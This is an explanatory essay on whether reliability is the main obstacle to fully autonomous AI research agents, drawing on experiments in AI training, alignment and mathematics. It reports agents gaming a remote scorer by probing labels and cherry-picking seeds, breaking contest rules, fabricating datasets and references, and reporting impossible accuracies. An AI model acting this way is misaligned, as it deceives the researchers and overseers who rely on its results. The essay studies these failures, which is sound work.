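# Is reliability the main obstacle to fully autonomous AI research agents?

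## What would a fully autonomous research agent have to do?

An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or a whole computer, and carries out steps of research without a person directing each one. Several organisations have built such systems and often call them "AI scientists". Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* lists The AI Scientist from the Japanese company Sakana AI, Robin and Kosmos from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, and Carl from the company Autoscience Institute. Reviewers for a 2025 AI conference, who did not know that Carl was a machine, accepted three of its four papers. People had contributed to those papers to varying degrees.

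A fully autonomous research agent would have to take a project from choosing the question, or at least the approach, to a trustworthy result without human correction. Researchers disagree about how far current agents are from doing this and what the obstacles are. A common view is that agents can do the work, but not reliably enough to be left unsupervised.

### How the loop runs

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, turns that text into action. At each turn, the harness sends the model its instructions, a list of the tools, and the record of the work so far. The model replies with an action, such as a command that starts a training run. The harness executes the command, adds the output (such as a table of scores or an error message) to the record, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the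 budget runs out.

The model itself usually stays the same throughout a project, so the agent's findings are in the record or in files it has saved. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a few days of code and logs will exceed that limit. Many harnesses then compact the record. The model summarizes the older part, the harness drops the original, and the work continues from the summary. If the summary includes "variant B scored higher" but omits "in a single run, before the bug fix", every later step may build on variant B.

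Larger context windows delay this problem but don't solve it. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. One of them called the ability to process more context "orthogonal to your ability to actually use that context".

### One project, from question to paper

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how agents have changed its work, notes that a failure at any step can constrain the entire research loop. How much harm the failure does depends a good deal on when someone notices it.

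Sparse attention is an example of an ordinary research project. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month implementing variants of it. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of a text to the others, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention saves money by skipping most pairs of pieces.

Someone first has to decide that making attention more efficient is worth weeks of effort. Six of the eight interviewees stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, though their descriptions suggest that this takes little time compared with engineering and debugging. A mistake here wastes a lot of work and is hard to notice, because every later step can go perfectly and still produce an answer that nobody needed.

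Next, the agent has to turn the question into a prediction that an experiment could contradict, such as that keeping a quarter of the pairs will halve the compute needed for long documents and lower accuracy by less than one point. The plan might compare the sparse model only with the full one and omit the obvious alternative, a smaller ordinary model that takes the same compute to run. The agent would then notice the gap only during analysis, if at all, after it had already run the experiment.

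The agent would then have to write the code. A bug that crashes the program wastes only minutes, but a silent bug, such as one that skips the wrong pairs, lets training finish and lowers the score. One interviewee considered silent bugs much harder to track down than explicit errors. Another pointed out that when an agent reports that a method from a paper failed, the researcher who delegated the work has to judge whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. A researcher who wrongly blames the method drops a good idea and probably won't return to it later in the project.

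Once it has scores, the agent has to work out what they mean. A half-point drop in accuracy could result from sparsity or from ordinary variation between two training runs. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues looked for methodological failures in two research agents. According to Undark, The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies of 95 and sometimes 100 percent on a task where the researchers had added noise that made such scores impossible. Both agents also seem to have made up datasets at times, while naming the original data in their final reports. The two systems date from 2025, so errors like these may have become rarer. They are still as harmful when they do occur, because the agent bases its next decision on the analysis.

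That decision usually means revising the plan. Owen describes the workflow as recursive, since an odd result prompts a hypothesis about its cause, and testing the hypothesis takes another small experiment, which may turn up another bug. So an agent has to let results change what it does next. Feng (2026), in *SlowLab*, tested agents on slow, irreversible experiments by having them plan a year of crops at a simulated greenhouse site. Three low-cost language-model agents did clearly worse than a standard statistical search method. They planted in two synchronous batches, so nothing they measured during the season changed what they planted. That probably doesn't explain their poor results, since the mid-season measurements didn't improve any method's result. Feng points instead to the settings the models started from and the experiments they tried. An agent that wastes a batch of machine-learning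 runs can pay for another, but it can't recover a wasted growing season.

A fully autonomous agent would finally have to write the paper, and any mistakes left in it would pass to readers who don't rerun the work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a twelve-week trial in which 936 agents published 936 studies, with each agent typically leading one study from literature review to publication. When evaluation relied on the manuscript text alone, the agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in experimental code. Executing the code and data caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed.

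### Verifiable work, capability and reliability

A verifier is anything that judges an agent's output, whether a test, a proof checker, an AI reviewer or a person. A task is verifiable if a program or a formal proof checker can score the result. For example, "Make this attention code twice as fast without changing its outputs" is verifiable. "Find out whether sparse attention is worth adopting" is open-ended, because it has no fixed metric or reference answer, and deciding what would count as success is part of the work.

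People sometimes use "open-ended" more loosely. One of Owen's interviewees gave the example of raising a model's score from 75% to 80% by whatever means the agent can find. A program can score the result of that task, so only the method is open-ended.

Reliability matters more for some research tasks than for others. Owen considers debugging one of the easier parts of AI research to automate, partly because fixes are easier to verify, which makes reliability less crucial. He considers analyzing results one of the harder parts, partly because it requires high reliability.

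Capability is what an agent can achieve in at least some runs. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds at work it can do, and how predictable its failures are. An agent that implements sparse attention correctly in three runs out of ten has the capability but is not reliable. A researcher with a good test suite could still pick out a working version, but without one wouldn't know which of the ten to trust. The same success rate would be much less of a problem if the agent failed only on one type of hardware, because the researcher would know when to check its work. Two interviewees wanted evaluations to examine reliability, for example by comparing best-case with average-case performance.

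Evaluators often combine difficulty and consistency in one measure, the time horizon. This is the length of the tasks an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Its 80% time horizon will be shorter.

To carry out a research project lasting several weeks, an agent has to do more than complete individual tasks. It needs self-direction, which includes planning, budgeting, dropping failed approaches and keeping to the goal without outside correction. It also needs research taste, the ability to judge which questions, ideas and experiments are worth the effort before the results are in. When a project produces no useful results, it can be hard to tell from outside whether the cause was a poor idea, poor self-direction or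 an error in a task, such as a bug in the code.

### The intern and the researcher

OpenAI has set itself the goal of building two systems, the first meant to assist researchers and the second to work autonomously. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

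On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, according to its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take an experienced person several days. Under this definition, people have already made the open-ended choices when the system starts a task, and they remain available to make the next ones. People at OpenAI still choose what to work on and which ideas and findings to follow up, and they make the final decisions on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system.

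The company's usage data fit that description. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's taxonomy, which divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of the output. But by mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly treats that number as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

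OpenAI describes the second goal more loosely, as an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that the company envisions a system of many agents, something like a laboratory inside a data centre. Under supervision, the agent would presumably decide what to do next while a person watches and can step in. But OpenAI does not specify how much correction a supervisor may give, so a system could meet the March 2028 goal and still fall short of full autonomy.

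The trial with 936 agents came closer to full autonomy. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), the people who ran its 35 laboratories picked the topics and provided the computers and money, but the rules left all programming, bug-fixing and revision of the papers to the agents. The agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. If everyone kept to the rules, the trial met the condition about human correction. That condition is easier to meet than getting a trustworthy result, since anyone can leave an agent alone.

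### What researchers expected in 2024

In Owen's interviews, which Epoch AI published in August 2024, eight people in the field named five obstacles.

| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it | Of these, expected substantial improvement within five years | What they had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | Somebody must inspect the agent's work, which can use up the time saved |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 | Raising a model's score with no route given |
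| Long-context reasoning | 3 | 1 | Making real use of a whole code repository |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 | Finding abstractions that suit both the research and the hardware |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 | Methods that work only at very large scale, with few precedents to learn from |

Reliability and open-ended planning tied for the most mentions among the eight interviewees. Nobody who raised deep reasoning or novelty predicted a substantial improvement within five years. The ranking should not carry much weight, because the sample is small and the counts depend on what each person happened to bring up. All eight expected automation over those five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results.

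They differed widely on how far it would go. Two expected agents to implement code and experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. One pessimist considered a 20 to 50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, OpenAI reports that its intern can do something close to what the two optimists forecast, though with frequent human steering. If that account is right, their forecast was too cautious about the date.

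Two interviewees also objected that researchers come to understand a problem partly by writing the code themselves, so they may interpret the results worse if they hand the coding over, even to a flawless agent. This objection is strongest against partial automation, because a fully autonomous agent would also have to interpret the results.

### Two claims about agents in 2026

By 2026 optimists could make the stronger claim that agents already do research when given enough compute and time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that reasoning models can "carry out research projects". He has an obvious interest in the matter, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that he was also calling on AI companies to slow down.

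The strongest version of the claim does not require agents to be dependable. Human research consists largely of failed attempts, and it is judged by whether it eventually produces good results. Agents can make many attempts in parallel, and a verifier can discard the failures. In a blind comparison reported by Times Higher Education, the agents' studies scored higher than human preprints on experimental rigour and clarity, though at least some of the ratings came from language models reading the text. A person may still pick the broad topic, but the head of a laboratory does roughly the same, and the staff still count as researchers. On this view, more compute and better models should gradually reduce the remaining weaknesses.

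The opposing view accepts much of this for verifiable work. In open-ended work, no program can discard the failures, so someone has to judge the results. On this view, agents cannot yet judge results or steer a long project well enough to replace that person. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, whose November 2026 update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and that people "remain a core part of the AI research loop". TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgment and experiment planning, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct.

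Some OpenAI researchers think the problem is that agents lack taste. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026) reports their complaint that agents produce "AI slop", which people must review closely before scaling anything up. The researchers responsible for pretraining GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, credited every core idea to people. According to the 936-agent study, stronger models should probably remove many of the coding and execution errors it documents, but original questions and durable conclusions still depend on human researchers. However, one researcher OpenAI interviewed had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

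## What have agents achieved with large amounts of compute and time?

Most of the evidence that agents already do research comes from verifiable problems, and some people who say agents can do research limit the claim to such problems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automated research on problems with a gradable outcome "is already practical". Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, wrote that agents can research any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, according to Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026). In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who worked on The AI Scientist, makes the broader claim that "the AI gets to be the scientist".

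### Propose, run, score, keep

Many of these systems search in the same way. A person supplies a working program and a way to score it. The agent changes the program, runs it and checks the score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another. It repeats this until the time or money runs out.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) was a forerunner. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an evolutionary search over algorithms and code. In this search, a language model proposed changes to earlier programs that had scored well, and an automatic evaluator scored the new versions. Google DeepMind reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks.

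In Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on a single GPU. Karpathy writes in *autoresearch* (2026) that only three files matter. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains the model and its training code, all of which the agent may change. The third contains instructions that a person writes in plain language.

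Each training run lasts five minutes, so the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is validation bits per byte. If the trained model assigns probability P to an unseen text of B bytes, the score is −log₂(P)/B. A model that predicts the text better assigns it a higher probability and gets a lower score. Suppose the best version so far scores 0.990. The agent raises the learning rate, trains for five minutes, gets 0.995 and undoes the change. It then tries a deeper network, gets 0.987 and keeps it.

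Karpathy let an agent run for two days, and it found about 20 helpful changes in 700 experiments. When he applied them to a larger model, training sped up by 11%. Roughly 97% of the experiments produced no improvement, but this hardly mattered because each failure took five minutes and a script detected it. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19% performance gain on company data after 37 experiments in one night.

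Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that also search for better models by trial and error. Those methods choose what to try largely through random variation or evolutionary rules. Karpathy answered that his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from previous experiments and can look things up on the internet. The development notes of Wen and colleagues give him some support. If a training run fails because its gradients explode, an evolutionary search receives only a bad score and may abandon the approach, while an agent can read the log, fix the setting and try again.

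A single agent can still run out of useful changes. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built teams of agents that criticise one another's proposals and share their failures. On the same kind of training problem, the teams reached a target score 1.9 times faster than autoresearch. Starting from a well-tuned version, the teams found seven more improvements and the single agent found none.

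*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) attributes successes like autoresearch to three conditions: a bounded domain, a short wait for each result and an objective that can be scored automatically. It argues that all three are weaker in academic research, since the significance of a result may take years to become clear. Several larger experiments have kept automatic scoring but given agents harder problems and more freedom in how to solve them.

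### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, an open problem in AI alignment. The task is to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. It represents a future problem in which people have to supervise systems smarter than themselves.

The strong model had about eight times as many parameters as the weak one. On the main dataset, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The researchers measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

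PGR = (accuracy with the new method − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in compute and model fees. The agents proposed their own methods, designed and ran experiments, and shared findings on a forum. They did better without a prescribed workflow, because they could first test an idea with little compute and run full training only if the results were promising.

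Some of the methods surprised the researchers. One checks whether the weak teacher's label for each example fits the labels of similar examples, using the strong model's internal representations to measure similarity. It then trains only on the half of the data that looks most consistent. This method scored 0.75.

People chose the problem, built the datasets and gave each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction. The directions helped a good deal, as a second team of nine agents without them soon converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower score. In *Import AI 454*, Clark (2026) calls proposing research directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research". Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Fellows Program supported part of the work. His description leaves out the scoring, which the researchers put substantial effort into making resistant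 to cheating, though they did not fully succeed.

A remote server kept the correct labels and scored each submission. The agents could submit without limit, so they could learn a correct label by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. They also retrained with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best. The 0.97 may therefore be somewhat too high, though the method behind it also worked on mathematics and coding datasets that the agents had not used to develop it. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They had tried only one way of drawing out the larger model's preferences and suspect that it worked poorly.

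### Fixing ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader test with better protection against cheating. The test covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to look for a training method that would reduce it. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

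The agents tried to raise the score on three to five public benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by fixing the behaviour on one benchmark and ignoring it on another. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

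The agents never saw the test examples, and another benchmark was hidden from them entirely. A separate model read their code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the public benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke these failures, the trained models did better on almost all of them. The word "reliably" in the title describes the whole search. The agents' reported result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, many of which did much worse.

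Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. The comparison is limited, though, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Scores were also geometric means, which penalise untested ideas heavily because failing to improve just one benchmark brings the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they point out that taking the best of 150 noisy scores favours the agents.

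They also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Assigned directions had helped in the earlier study, and the results may differ because the later agents used a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature. Because of that survey, even the agents without a human idea drew on published human work.

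Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals" that this kind of automated work could become practical soon. It has not tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Ten thousand runs on a training contest

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors on the contest's main small-model track between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, people cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

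Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, entered agents in a newer track of the contest. Contestants in this track must reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible, and may change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights during training) and related settings. The contest's organiser, Keller Jordan, set the problem, and a statistical test on the measured loss guards against lucky runs.

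Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, both beating the human record of 2,990.

A 2% improvement on a record that skilled people were competing for is a real result, but the agents had help. Prime Intellect's staff intervened around 100 times, mostly to check progress, but also when agents broke the rules, fixated on one method or needed a restart. Opus repeatedly stopped and waited for instructions even though it had been told to continue. Both agents also built on methods that human contestants had published. When the company required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

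Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, reports on 18 models that worked on the same problem without internet access, some for more than a week. Each agent started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, reducing this to 2,726. The human record by then was 2,600, in an entry still awaiting acceptance, so Claude Fable 5 closed about 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. To count as a record, a recipe had to beat the target on average over eight runs with fixed random seeds, by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

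GPT-5.5's result in this test was 3,234 steps, worse than its 2,950 in May. It had less time and compute in August, so the comparison is rough, but access to other people's ideas probably explains much of the difference. The stronger models depended less on that access. Prime Intellect found that almost all the models had similar ideas, and that the best ones ran better experiments. These models repeated borderline tests, removed components that had stopped helping and returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe changed. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the company could not tell whether that was because of the contest or the models.

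### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has an unusually strict verifier in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Lean's core either accepts or rejects a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

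Besides checking the answer, someone has to check that the problem is still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

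By August 2026 OpenAI had much better evidence, having announced ten mathematical results from GPT-6 Astra with Lean proofs. The company acknowledged that Astra had failed on other major problems but did not say how many. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* called for a test on a set of open problems fixed in advance, "where every failure counts".

On 1 September, Epoch AI published a test in which models try to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Bloom chose the conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of the first five systems tested, solved two of the 68 problems (3%). It has reportedly solved five across all attempts, at a cost of more than $220,000.

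Astra solved two open mathematical problems without human help, and Lean checked the proofs. That would have been remarkable a few years ago, but Astra failed on 66 other problems under the same conditions. People, AI systems or both had solved 17 of the problems in the set by the end of October, according to Epoch AI (2026), so the set was not hopelessly hard.

On 6 October OpenAI released a far larger body of work, 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, from a model it had not yet made public. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing the number of groups by the number of problems doesn't give a success rate, because a group can contain several results and OpenAI decided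 what to include. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The same model spent much longer on a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI had published the model's proposed solution in September. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model worked on the problem for about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying the proof took another 17. Two mathematicians working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied.

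The 722 manuscripts have not been fully checked. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI says an internal audit found the errors, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

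Three withdrawals out of 722 is low, but it reflects only the errors found so far. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

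It isn't entirely clear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the more specialised questions and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose some of its own problems, a task that people did in the other experiments. It would then matter even more whether the questions were worth asking, which Lean cannot check.

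### Papers that passed peer review

Sakana AI's The AI Scientist-v2 had much more freedom. Researchers gave it a general topic, and it surveyed the literature, chose a hypothesis, ran experiments and wrote a paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored one above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Clune estimated that each paper took up to 15 hours and cost about $140 to produce.

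The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so two of three average papers would typically have been accepted. Clune describes the papers as "okay but not great". He found some of the ideas creative, but the papers' problems included invented references, duplicated figures and a lack of methodological rigour. Still, the result was new for a system that needed only a topic. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says a graduate student might take a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper.

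The company Intology reported that a paper by its system, Zochi, had been accepted to the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. People verified the results before submission, helped prepare the manuscript and corresponded with the reviewers, so the acceptance is better evidence about what Zochi and those people can do together than about full autonomy.

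Peer reviewers can assess open-ended work that no program can score, but their judgments are inconsistent. NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, tested its review process in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Reviewers also aren't expected to check every technical detail. In a stricter test by Kirgis and colleagues, researchers judged two attempts by agents to answer the questions behind the researchers' own unpublished papers, and rejected both.

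Inconsistent reviewing makes it especially important to know how many papers a developer submitted. Sakana's team disclosed all three of its workshop submissions, but developers don't have to do this. At $140 each, 100 papers would cost $14,000. If reviewers mistakenly accepted 5% of bad papers, a developer who submitted 100 bad papers could expect about five acceptances and might announce only those. Readers couldn't distinguish that developer's system from one that wrote five good papers and had all five accepted.

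## When can repeated attempts make up for unreliability?

Karpathy's autoresearch showed that an agent that usually fails can still be useful if it can try many times and there is a way to pick out the successes. Calculating how many attempts it needs takes only simple probability, but picking out the successes is usually harder.

### At least one success, or all of them

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one gives no information about the next. The agent fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which evaluators call pass@k, is therefore

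pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5%, an agent that makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^50).

The chance that all k attempts succeed is much lower:

pass^k = p^k

The same agent has practically no chance of getting three attempts right in a row. Even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten right in a row. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, measures capability, while pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, measures reliability. When pass^k is far below pass@k, success depends heavily on what the agent happens to try, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). Pass@k matters to a mathematician who wants one proof of a conjecture, while pass^k matters to a laboratory that wants to stop checking its agent's routine analyses.

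Repeated attempts are less practical when successes are very rare, because many more are needed. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 59 attempts if each has a 5% chance of success, and 598 if each has a 0.5% chance. If the chance is zero, more attempts won't help.

### Attempts that fail in the same way

These formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is often untrue. Two attempts by the same agent share a model, a harness and a set of instructions, so an agent that misunderstands a task once will probably misunderstand it again.

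Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so the first formula predicts that five attempts will solve 97% of the tasks, but they will still solve only 50%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share hidden conditions, such as the difficulty of the task, the formulas never underestimate pass@k or overestimate pass^k. Shared conditions therefore make an agent more consistent and its retries less useful.

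*Unsatz* (2026) tested two agents on 80 scientific discovery problems, giving each agent three attempts per problem. Later attempts succeeded 70% of the time when the agent had solved the problem on its first attempt, but only 6% of the time when it had failed. The overall success rate for later attempts was about 20%, so anyone who used that average to plan retries of the failed problems would have been far too optimistic.

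Retries sometimes don't help. In one group of analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 equalled its pass^3, which means the model got each task right on all three attempts or on none.

### Recognising the good results

Fifty attempts at a 5% success rate produce two or three good results on average, mixed in with the bad ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of good results and 20% of bad ones. At the same success rate, 1,000 attempts produce about 50 good results and 950 bad ones. The verifier accepts 45 of the good ones and 190 of the bad ones, so only about 19% of the results it accepts are good. If it accepted just 1% of the bad results, or about ten, then about 83% of the accepted results would be good.

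More generally, if the verifier accepts a share t of good results and a share f of bad ones,

share of accepted results that are good = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

False acceptances do so much damage because bad results outnumber good ones by 19 to 1. Rejecting good results is a smaller problem, because a verifier that rejected half of them but never accepted a bad one would only double the number of attempts needed.

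*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted results at random. If s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts any given result, the system succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − s)^N] × tp / s

The part in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and the rest is the share of accepted results that are good. With p at 5% and t at 90%, the formula gives these values:

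| Attempts | Agent produces at least one good result | System submits a good result, f = 20% | System submits a good result, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% | 35% |
| 50 | 92% | 19% | 78% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 19% | 83% |

Repeated attempts can make up for unreliability only to the extent that something can recognise a good result. With the weaker verifier, going from 10 attempts to 200 raises the chance of submitting a good result by about one percentage point. After 200 attempts, the agent has almost certainly produced a good result, but the system still submits a bad one four times out of five.

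Even the weaker verifier would save work if a person made the final check. Without a verifier, that person would have to read 20 results on average to find a good one, compared with about five with the weaker verifier and just over one with the stronger. That saving makes a supervised agent more useful, but a fully autonomous agent has nobody to make the final check.

Checking every result twice helps less than two independent checks would, because a reviewer that overlooks a bug will probably overlook it again. Repeated checks of the same result are no more independent than repeated attempts. If two checks by the weaker verifier were independent, keeping only the results that passed both would raise the share of good ones from 19% to 52%.

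Recent engineering agents have this problem. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could test their work on example cases, but the final score came from hidden ones. On two tasks, the researchers gave finished runs another hour and told some agents to check every change against the example cases and keep the original if nothing did better. These agents resubmitted their work unchanged 18% of the time, compared with 3% for agents given a neutral instruction, but their hidden scores were no better.

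### When more attempts make things worse

The table is optimistic in using the same false acceptance rate for every task. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the rate for short programming tasks. They let models retry until a program passed a task's original tests, then ran a larger set of tests to see whether the program was correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

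As the number of attempts increased, a larger share of the programs that passed were wrong. Models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. Weaker models also produced more of these false successes, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

A false success may also do more harm than a real one does good. If it does four times as much harm, accepted results are worth using only when more than 80% of them are good. The stronger verifier in the example just meets that standard, and the weaker one falls far short. At the same ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing were free. Those models are now old, but the same kind of limit applies to newer models whenever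 their verifier accepts some bad results.

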